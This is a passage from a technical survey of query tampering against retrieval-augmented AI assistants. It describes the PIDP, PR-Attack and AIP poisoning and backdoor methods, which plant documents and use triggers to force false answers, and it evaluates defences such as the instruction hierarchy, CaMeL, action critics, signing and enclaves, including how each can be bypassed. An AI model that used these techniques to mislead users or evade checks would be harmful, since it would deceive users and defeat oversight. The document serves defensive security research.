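The fixed suffix makes more sense for an attacker who can't react to each question. He might have lost access to a gateway after changing a setting that adds standard text to every request. The author of a prompt that other people copy is in a similar position.

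Timing is another reason to prepare the passages in advance. If the firm rebuilds its search index every five working days, an attacker who sees an interesting question on Monday can't plant a matching page in time to influence the answer. But if he already has a page in the index, he can change the question so that the search finds it.

### PR-Attack

Almost a year before PIDP, *PR-Attack* (Jiao, Wang and Yang, 2025) paired a manipulated prompt with planted text in a way that is harder to notice. The attacker supplies users with a prompt, for example through an online service that sells prompts, and plants one 20-token text for each question he wants to target. The system answers a targeted question falsely only when the supplied prompt contains a trigger word, and correctly otherwise.

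In the paper's example, a user who asks what caused an earthquake normally reads about tectonic plates. In the tense days after an earthquake, the attacker activates the trigger, and the system answers that a nuclear test caused it.

The supplied prompt also contains a soft prompt, which is a set of trained numbers that the model receives in place of ordinary words. Jiao and colleagues train the soft prompt θ together with the planted texts. In simplified form, they minimize this sum over the target questions:

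Σ [ −log p(false answer | Q, T, trigger, θ) − log p(correct answer | Q, T, θ) − λ sim(Q, Γ) ]

Q is the user's question, T is the retrieved passages and Γ is the planted text for that question. The first term falls as the false answer becomes more likely with the trigger, and the second falls as the correct answer becomes more likely without it. The third, weighted by λ, rewards planted text that resembles the question, so that the retriever finds it. The method alternates between improving the planted texts with the soft prompt fixed and training the soft prompt with the texts fixed.

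Jiao and colleagues tested six models with one to seven billion parameters. PR-Attack succeeded on 91% to 100% of the questions, compared with 51% to 86% for PoisonedRAG, which also had only one planted text per question. With the trigger off, the models answered 84% to 97% of the questions correctly, more than the 62% to 92% with ordinary retrieval and no attack, probably because the training also rewards correct answers.

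Unlike PIDP, PR-Attack requires the attacker to know the target questions in advance and to use the model's gradients to train the soft prompt. Commercial chat services normally accept only text, so a soft prompt wouldn't work there. PR-Attack also requires the attacker to keep control of the prompt if he wants to switch the trigger on later, which rules out a prompt that the user has copied once.

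Wang and colleagues' overview table gives PR-Attack an average success rate of 97.167%, one point below PIDP. They seem to have copied this number instead of running the attack, because it is exactly the mean of the 18 success rates in Jiao and colleagues' paper, and PR-Attack doesn't appear in the main comparison on the eight newer models. The difference between the two methods is meaningless because the tests used different models and different numbers of planted texts.

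### A prompt template that people want to use

A third method works with plain text. In *AIP* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025), an attacker publishes a useful prompt template on GitHub or a forum and plants five documents in the corpus. One template asks for affordable medicines and shares a phrase with the planted documents. If a user adds a question about parasites, the search finds those documents and the system recommends the attacker's product. If she uses the same template to ask about kidney disease, she gets an ordinary answer.

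Chaturvedi and colleagues stress that their attack doesn't alter the user's query, but whether that is true depends on what counts as the query. The user knowingly adds the template but doesn't know that a phrase in it steers the search, so the attack is at least close to query tampering.

The attack succeeded on 92% to 95% of the targeted questions in three collections. It still worked on 76% of the medical questions after the researchers changed five words of the template, so a user who edits it lightly would not be safe. The success rate was 81% with Gemini and 100% with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. However, the tests appear to have been small, since most of the medical results are multiples of 1/21, which suggests about 21 questions. The researchers also used a language model to adapt the collections to their templates.

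| | PIDP-Attack | PR-Attack | AIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the text gets into the prompt | A compromised component appends it | The attacker supplies the prompt | The user adopts a public template |
| Questions affected | All | Those chosen in advance | Those on a chosen subject |
| Planted texts in the main test | Five per dataset | One per question | Five |
| What the user receives | An answer to another question | A false answer to her question | A biased answer to her question |
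| Access to the model's internals | No | Yes | No |

### Newer models

No other group appears to have published a replication of PIDP-Attack, and its results don't cover the leading commercial models. All eight models in the main table have weights anyone can download. On MS MARCO, the attack succeeded least often against the two gpt-oss models, but it still worked on about 90% of the questions.

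Research on planted documents suggests that results on one model may not carry over to another. *Architecture Matters* (2026) reports that systems based on Claude were markedly more resistant than others in a benchmark of 13 poisoning attacks. PIDP might well succeed less often against a Claude model too.

A model that resists planted documents may still follow an instruction that arrives in the user's own message. A newer model might recognize PIDP's stock wording and ignore it. It might also interpret the suffix as a sign that the user has changed her mind and now wants to know about *Inception*. In that case, its developers would have trained it to follow the suffix.

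### Is combined access realistic?

Researchers who study planted documents usually assume that the attacker can't change the user's query. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) lists this among the common assumptions, and Chaturvedi and colleagues call control of user queries "often infeasible in practice". An attack that requires both kinds of access is even less likely. If an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of gaining each, and the two are independent, he has a 1 in 100 chance of gaining both. He also leaves two sets of traces, and PIDP stops working as described if the company removes either the suffix or the planted pages.

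An attacker's chances of changing the query and of planting a document are often not independent. An employee who can edit the wiki needs only a way to change a colleague's question. Someone who breaks into the server that runs the assistant may reach both the incoming questions and the index. If the assistant searches the public web, anyone can publish a page, but they still have to get it to rank in the search results.

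The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found are a mild real-world example of one party controlling both the query and the document. The company behind the button writes both the prompt sent to the visitor's assistant and the web page to be summarized. It doesn't have to manipulate a ranking, because the prompt specifies the page. No comparable case is publicly known for private collections like the HR assistant's.

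An attacker who controls a two-way gateway can write "ten days" into the reply himself, but planting a page gives him a document behind the citation. The page can also stay hidden from everyone else. For example, he could plant a page about leave under an invented contract type, "Z-14". Ordinary questions about leave would rarely retrieve it if the genuine policies match them better. When the head of HR asks about leave, the gateway adds "under contract Z-14" to her question. She gets a false number with a working citation, while a colleague who tests the assistant with her original question gets the right answer. This attack is closer to PR-Attack and AIP than to PIDP, and it relies on reading the question, which PIDP's attacker doesn't do. None of the three papers tests it.

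## Which defences still work when the query is false

When a gateway adds "under contract Z-14" to a question from the head of HR, every later step can still work as designed. The assistant labels the text as a user message, finds documents she is allowed to read, and answers from them. A filter for forged documents might catch a planted page that matches the added words. But if the gateway only changed "parental" to "sick", the retrieved documents would be genuine and the filter would find nothing wrong. A detector based on the model's uncertainty would also miss the change, because the model would answer confidently.

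A system can check whether a text has the authority to instruct the model, and whether it is authentic, meaning that it is what the user sent. If the employee pastes an article and asks for a summary, the article is authentic, but instructions inside it have no authority. If a gateway rewrites her question, the new version arrives with her authority even though she didn't send it.

Models judge authority largely by role labels. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), even training data not designed to teach this habit reinforces it, because the replies mostly obey system and user messages. The paper concludes that correct labelling is a security requirement, and gives examples in which an attacker disguises tool results as privileged messages. An attacker who rewrites the user's question does not need to disguise it, because the application itself labels it as a user message.

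### The instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed the ranking of system, user and tool messages described earlier. A lower-ranking instruction is aligned if it fits the rules and goals of the higher-ranking ones, and the model should then follow it. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction, or refuse if it can't proceed otherwise. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer attacks as if it had never seen the lower-ranking text. Its resistance to theft of the system message improved by 63%, and its resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks.

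"The Instruction Hierarchy" defines user messages as "an end user's inputs to the model", but it ranks them the same way even if the end user didn't write them. If the HR assistant's system message says "Answer only from company policy", a question about sick leave is aligned with it, so a well-trained model answers. If the gateway replaces that question with a request for the text of the system message, the model should refuse. The hierarchy therefore still enforces the developer's rules on a changed question. A developer who adds "Never disclose another person's salary" gets some protection against a salary question that an attacker asks in the employee's name.

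*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the instruction hierarchy to five levels. More levels help a developer separate more kinds of sources, but a tampered query still has whatever level the application assigns to the user.

Luo and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. Besides altering replies, they tested a relay that rewrites the query before it reaches the model. These are averages over five models on the ASB benchmark:

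| Attack | Success | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Command added to the user's message | 42.6% | 47.4% |
| Command in a tool result | 28.1% | 42.5% |
| Altered reply | 89.1% | 34.1% |
| Rewritten query | 98.9% | 9.9% |

The models refused almost half of the injected commands but only a tenth of the rewritten queries. Luo and colleagues included query rewriting only as an upper bound, and it failed on one set of programming problems. There, rewritten queries put a hidden weakness into none of the solutions that passed the public tests, while altered replies put one into 99.7%.

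### StruQ, SecAlign and the trusted user

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) splits the model's input into a prompt, which is the developer's instruction, and data, which includes the user's text. It trains the model to follow only the instructions in the prompt. It assumes that an attacker can change the data in any way but "cannot modify the prompt".

Separating the user's question, as data, from the developer's prompt gives some protection against query tampering. Suppose the developer's prompt is "Answer the employee's question from company policy" and the employee's question goes in the data part. If a gateway adds an order to give a wrong number, the model should ignore it. But if the gateway changes "parental" to "sick", the model answers about sick leave, because the developer told it to answer whatever question is there. StruQ kept the success rate of all manually written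 attacks below 2%, but an attack that optimizes its wording still succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97% without StruQ.

SecAlign keeps the split and trains the model on pairs of responses, one that follows the real instruction and one that follows the injected one. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates mostly below 10% for optimized attacks by an attacker who knows the instruction and the prompt format but can't modify either. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) objects that the published success rates for StruQ and SecAlign were based mainly on a single injected command, "Print exactly Hacked!"

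*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), the successor to SecAlign, moves user messages to the trusted side, alongside system messages, and adds an "input" role for outside text. On Llama 3.3 70B, it cut the success rate of injected commands from 53.8% to 0.5% on one agent benchmark and from 14.7% to 1.9% on another, with little loss of ordinary performance. It assumes that the attacker "cannot change trusted messages", their roles or the software that assembles the input. During training, the preferred response is always the model's answer to the user message, so the training does not teach the model to resist an order that a gateway has put in that message.

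A general assistant could not easily go back to StruQ's arrangement, because a model that ignored all instructions in user messages would be of little use to an employee who asks for three bullet points in Spanish.

A trusted user message can also set off an attack that began elsewhere. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tests instructions that arrive in a tool result and stay dormant until a later message triggers them. The released 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model blocked every injected command meant to take effect immediately. The dormant ones still succeeded in 11.8% of 2,002 test episodes, always after a harmless message in the user's role. An attacker who controls the query could write the triggering message instead of waiting for the employee to send it.

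### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL in 2025 to stop injected instructions without relying on the model to recognize them. One model, the planner, "takes the trusted user query" (*CaMeLoT*, 2026) and writes a program for the task. A second model reads untrusted material such as emails but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the developer's policies.

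An email can change a value in the planner's program but can't add a step to it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this property, control-flow integrity, as execution that stays within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. If an attacker changes the instruction from q to q', the planner writes a program for q' and the interpreter follows it, so the system still satisfies the definition.

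Their experiment nearly shows this happening. They gave CaMeL to each of three agents and told the first, an orchestrator, to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator's and database agent's planners never saw that instruction, so their programs didn't change. But the orchestrator's program put the summary into its message to a notification agent, which treats such messages as coming from its user. The notification agent's planner read the planted instruction and added the email.

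Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. It is prompt laundering between programs, in which the notification agent receives a tampered query. Such cases were rare in their wider benchmark, where attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels, and no attack succeeded against it. It works because the orchestrator can identify which text came from the database, but the HR assistant has no way to identify which words came from a gateway.

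*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a screen. It assumes an attacker can't access or modify the planner, but a flaw like ShadowPrompt would let him send the planner a request without doing either. The planner would then write a complete plan for the attacker's task.

CaMeL's data policies can still help, depending on what they check. Peters-Gill and colleagues give the example of a rule against emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. If a changed question asks the assistant to send the reorganization plan to an outsider, this rule blocks the email even though the planner processes the request as the employee's own. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) has a different example, in which the subject and body of an email must come from trusted sources. An attacker's text in the user's message would count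 as trusted and pass. The paper's guarantee covers only data labelled untrusted.

Even the rule about readers doesn't stop a two-way gateway from copying the plan, because the assistant may send it to the employee.

CaMeL can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. When Luo and colleagues ran it with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 37.9% of users' tasks, compared with 87.2% without a defence or an attack. A relay between the agent and the planner could insert its own line at the start of the planner's program, and this attack succeeded in 50.1% of cases. Foerster and colleagues retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

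Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that CaMeL assumes the user's prompt can be trusted. They propose screening each prompt for suspicious links, unusual wording and phrases such as "ignore all previous", which they say takes less than five milliseconds. They write for a security vendor and publish no data for that figure. The screening would probably catch PIDP's suffix, but a question about sick leave contains none of the features it checks for.

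### Checks that compare actions with the request

Another group of defences lets an agent act only if the action serves the user's request. In *The Task Shield* (2024), Jia, Qin and colleagues state their principle as "the user instructions define the objectives of the conversation". Their system uses a model to extract a set of tasks T from the user's messages. It then gives each proposed instruction or tool call e a score between 0 and 1 for how much it contributes to each task t, and blocks e if

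Σ contributes(e, t) = 0

where the sum runs over all tasks in T. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, this lowered the success rate of the main attack from 47.7% to 2.1%.

If a gateway changes the question before it reaches the HR assistant, T contains "find the number of sick leave days", which comes from the attacker's question. A search for the sick leave policy then contributes to T and passes the check, so making the check more reliable also makes it enforce the attacker's question more reliably.

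Checking the query can work better if the attacker sits between the agent and its model, because the agent still has the original question and can compare it with the search the model returns. A search for parking rules should score zero and be blocked, but a search for sick leave might pass because it also concerns leave, and the check blocks only searches that contribute nothing. The check also has to avoid the attacker's router. Jia and colleagues used the same model for the agent and the shield, and a company that does this through one router gives the attacker access to both conversations.

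Later checks can be just as lenient. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), a defence against malicious tool descriptions, tells its checking model to approve a tool by default and reject it only if it is "completely unrelated to the task". This stage doesn't check the tool's parameters, which would include the words "sick leave" in a search.

Google built a similar check into Chrome's AI agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a critic, a separate model that can veto any action that doesn't serve "the user's stated goal". The critic receives only a short description of each action, to keep web pages from influencing it. Google Cloud's account refers to the user's "original goal", but neither account describes a check that the goal is what the user typed. If an extension has rewritten the request, the critic compares each action with the rewritten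 version.

Some of Chrome's other limits don't depend on the request. The agent asks before it opens banking or medical sites on a fixed list, and before it signs in with a saved password. It is also supposed to ask before purchases, payments and messages. A remote gateway can't press a button that the browser displays, so these confirmations are harder to forge than a "yes" typed into a chat. Chrome limits which websites the agent may use, but it chooses them by their relevance to the task, so a false task can lead it to allow the wrong sites.

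The employee's permissions also limit the damage, and a company can limit it further by giving each request fewer rights than she has. *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025) describes a proposal called Encrypted Prompt, in which the user's device attaches a protected list of current permissions to each message and the server checks that list before carrying out any action. If the list for a leave question covers only the leave policies, a gateway that changes the query to request the reorganization plan gets nothing, though it can still request a different leave policy from the one she asked about.

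### Signing the question

To establish what the user sent, a system needs evidence from her side of the connection. Luo and colleagues' sign-c provides it with a small program beside the user's software, called a shim, and a matching program at the model provider:

1. The shim reduces the outgoing request to a standard form, hashes it and signs the hash together with a session and turn number.
2. The provider's program verifies the signature and rejects the request if the text has changed.
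3. After the model replies, the provider signs a record that covers both the request and the reply.
4. The shim recomputes that record from the request it sent and the reply it received, and rejects any mismatch.

The signed record is

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s is the session, t the turn, q the request and c the part of the reply that the agent will execute. H is a hash, a short fingerprint of a text, and κ converts a message to its standard form. The session and turn numbers prevent an attacker from reusing an old signed message.

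The standard form is necessary because honest relays reorder fields and change spacing, which would invalidate a signature on the raw bytes. In the tests, sign-c with κ rejected none of 694 genuine replies and blocked every tampered one. The tests covered reordered fields and changed spacing but not conversion between providers' formats.

They also measured blocking only on replies, where κ keeps the tool calls and the reason the model stopped but drops ordinary prose. An employee's question is ordinary prose, so a version for the HR assistant would need a standard form that keeps her words and ignores only what surrounds them.

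The signing and encryption add a median of only about 3 milliseconds to a call in which the model takes almost 18 seconds, and signing and verifying the request adds another 0.16 milliseconds. The bigger obstacle is that the provider has to take part. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed what four vendors offer for signing tool calls. Besides Anthropic's signed thinking blocks, mentioned earlier, it lists a structure check at OpenAI and an audit log at AWS Bedrock, neither of which signs individual calls. A user can't tell from any of these features whether her question arrived unchanged.

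The shim must also be set up in advance to require the provider's signature, or a relay could remove the signature unnoticed. Luo and colleagues therefore install the provider's key and policy with the shim. If the reseller also supplies the shim, this protection fails unless someone else vouches for the software.

A signature can't reveal a change made before the device signs. If an extension has replaced "parental" with "sick", the company even gains cryptographic evidence that the employee asked a question she didn't ask. Pasted text and prepared links cause the same problem. Luo and colleagues exclude malicious software on the user's side from their threat model.

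A company could have the employee read and approve each question on a separate device before signing it, as some hardware wallets do for payments. That would stop most extensions from tampering with the question, but few people would do it for a question about leave. It makes more sense for requests that move money or send files out of the company.

It also matters where a system computes a check, because the check can detect only changes made after that point. *A2AS* (2025) attaches a hash to each prompt, based on its content, origin and metadata, so that an application can reject a prompt that has changed. If the HR assistant's server computes that hash when the question arrives, the hash cannot reveal a change that a gateway in front of the server has already made.

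### Gateways that rewrite for good reasons

A strict signature also blocks legitimate changes. A gateway that removes names and a rewriter that expands "And if we adopt?" both invalidate the employee's signature.

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) handles this by recording where each prompt came from. Every prompt carries its text, an identifier, its parent's identifier, a policy and metadata, and the agent signs all five together. The employee's follow-up would be the parent, and "How many days of leave does an employee get after adopting a child?" would be its child. The child inherits the limits of the parent's policy. If the policy allows only searches of the leave documents, a child prompt for a password fails the check.

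The agent makes this signature with its own key, so the signature shows which software produced the new text but not that the employee agreed to it. A broken rewriter can change "parental leave" to "sick leave" and sign the result as derived from the original without violating a policy that allows both. An investigator can still compare the two texts. Guan's receipts provide the same kind of evidence for a gateway.

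A company that wants its gateway to redact names from queries has to trust the gateway. It can have the gateway verify the employee's signature, make the change, keep both versions and sign the new one. This stops attackers who change the query before or after it passes through the gateway, but not someone who has taken over the gateway and its key.

### Encryption to an attested enclave

An intermediary that can't read a question can't change it in a chosen way. One way to prevent reading is to encrypt the question for an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. The user's device asks the enclave for an attestation, a hardware-signed statement containing a fingerprint of the running program. If the fingerprint matches the one the provider has published, the device encrypts the question so that only that program can decrypt it.

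Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, works broadly this way for requests that an iPhone can't process itself. Xie and colleagues' AEGIS uses the same approach to protect the router, which can still read the question.

Luo and colleagues explain that encrypting the whole message breaks an ordinary router's service, because the router has to read which model the customer wants. Their system encrypts the body and leaves the model's name readable, which adds about 0.3 milliseconds to the request and 0.1 to the reply. A program in front of the model decrypts the message, without using an enclave. A customer who wants proof of what happens after that point also needs attestation, which ties the provider to particular hardware and requires it to publish fingerprints of its software.

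Even when a customer's question is encrypted, her device needs to sign it or prove its own identity inside the encrypted connection, because encryption doesn't prove who wrote the question. A relay that holds her login could replace her encrypted message with one it encrypted for the same enclave. Her device would detect that the reply doesn't belong to her session, but by then the assistant might have sent an email based on the false question.

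The HR assistant has a further problem because its own server has to read the question to search. If only the model runs in an enclave, the question is in plain text at the gateway, on the application server and in the rewriter. To protect it on the entire route, the company would have to run the search inside an enclave too, and give up any gateway that inspects questions.

### Showing the user what arrived

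The server could return the question it received, and the page could display it above the answer. An employee who asked about parental leave and reads "You asked: How many days of sick leave do I get?" has a good chance of noticing the change. The page should also show the text the assistant searched with, because tampering in the rewriter changes only that text.

A two-way gateway can restore the original wording in this echo as easily as it changed the question, so the server has to sign the echo. Software can then make the comparison, as sign-c's fourth step does with the hash of the request. The employee doesn't need to read anything unless her device and the server have the same false question.

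An extension produces that case, so an accurate echo of the request has to appear outside the browser, for instance in the company's phone app. Among the products discussed here, the closest thing to an echo is the work log in which Chrome's agent lists each of its steps while the user watches. A user may notice a strange step in the log, but Parker doesn't describe it as a copy of the request.

Echoing the received query back to the user is easy for the system but takes up the user's attention. It works well for a one-line question but badly for a page of pasted text that the user didn't read before sending. The echo also has to make invisible characters visible, or the user won't see a sentence hidden in them.

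### Labelling pasted text

A web page can detect when a user pastes text into a text box, so it could mark that text and send it in a separate field. The application would then put the pasted text in a low-authority role and leave it out of the search unless the question requires it. Models that follow OpenAI's rule on quoted text would no longer have to infer where pasted material begins and ends.

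Meta-SecAlign, a model that anyone can download, already has an input role that can hold such text. Tallam and Miller propose a similar label for uploaded files, which would keep a file's values out of irreversible actions without special permission. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) adds cryptographic signatures to the parts of a prompt, so that text can't move from an untrusted part to a trusted one without detection. The signatures protect the application's labels even when those labels are wrong.

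This defence inconveniences people who paste their own instructions. An employee might draft a long request in a text editor and paste it into the assistant, which would then treat it as material to read rather than instructions to follow. The page could ask her whether she wants the assistant to follow the request, but this would add a click.

Labelling pasted text helps against commands in it. A label doesn't correct a false claim about the law in a pasted paragraph, and leaving that paragraph out of the search can make the answer worse if the user is asking about it. A browser extension can enter text as if the user had typed it, so that text gets no label. The application could give text from a prepared link the same label as pasted text, but the link's only purpose may be to supply the question.

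### Comparing logs at both ends

A company can detect changes afterwards by recording each question on the user's device and again where the application receives it. A program matches the two records by a shared number and reports any differences. Liu and colleagues' local log could serve as the record on the device. At 1.26 kilobytes per entry, the hypothetical firm with 5,000 questions a day would store about 6.3 megabytes daily.

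Privacy is a bigger concern than storage, since the logs would contain every question about illness, pregnancy and pay. The firm could store hashes of the questions instead. But anyone with the log could hash "How many days of parental leave do I get?" and look for a match, so the hash should also depend on a secret key. An investigator who has only the hashes can tell that a question changed but not how it changed.

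Legitimate rewriting also triggers alarms here, unless the gateway records the query both before and after it rewrites it. The comparison requires access to both ends, which a reseller's customer doesn't have. It also misses the change if an extension alters the query before the device logs it, because both records then contain "sick".

### Sending test questions

A customer that can't see the query the retriever receives can still send questions whose correct results it knows. For example, it could add a harmless page containing a unique code to its corpus, ask for the code every hour, and check that the assistant cites that page. Unlike Dragos's decoys, these questions can reveal rewriting.

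A more general method is to send the same prompts many times both through the relay and directly to the provider, then test whether the two sets of replies follow the same statistical pattern. Luo and colleagues tried an existing test of this kind, Model Equality Testing. It flagged 90.0% of the runs in which the relay had rewritten the query, but only 54.2% of those in which the relay had altered the reply and had the model smooth the wording. At the setting they used, it would also flag about one honest relay in twenty. A relay that substitutes a cheaper model could also fail the test, even if it leaves the query unchanged.

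Both methods cost extra model calls, and both assume that the attacker treats test questions like real ones. If he changes a random one in a thousand, the chance that n tests include at least one changed question is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

With 100 tests this is about 10%, and with about 3,000 it is 95%. If he changes only questions from the head of HR, the firm would have to send the tests from her account, in her usual style, and at times when she might be working.

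### Which defence covers which route

In the table, "yes" means the defence prevents or reveals a changed question on that route if the company sets it up as described. "Limits damage" means the changed question goes through, but the permissions and data rules still limit what it can do.

| Route | Signature | Encryption to an enclave | Echo of the received question | Label on pasted text | Log comparison | Test questions | Permissions and data rules |
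|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted text | No | No | Only if she rereads it | Yes for commands, no for false claims | No | No | Limits damage |
| Prepared link | No | No | Only if she reads it | Only if the page also labels text from links | No | No | Limits damage |
| Browser extension | No, unless she approves the text on another device | No | On another device | No | No | Only from an affected machine | Limits damage |
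| Gateway before the application | Yes | Yes, if the application runs in the enclave | Yes, if the server signs it | No | Yes | Partly | Limits damage |
| Rewriter inside the application | Shows both texts, if the rewriter signs its changes | Only against the server's operator, if the rewriter runs in the enclave | Yes, if it includes the search text | No | Yes, if the log includes the search text | Partly | Limits damage |
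| Router between application and model | Yes, if the application signs and the provider verifies | Yes, if the model runs in the enclave | Yes, if the provider signs it | No | Only with the provider's log | Partly | Limits damage from tools, but the router can read the whole prompt |
| Chain of resellers | Yes, if the provider verifies | Yes, if the provider offers it | Yes, if the provider signs it | No | Rarely possible | Partly, without showing which reseller is responsible | Limits damage from tools, but every reseller can read the whole prompt |
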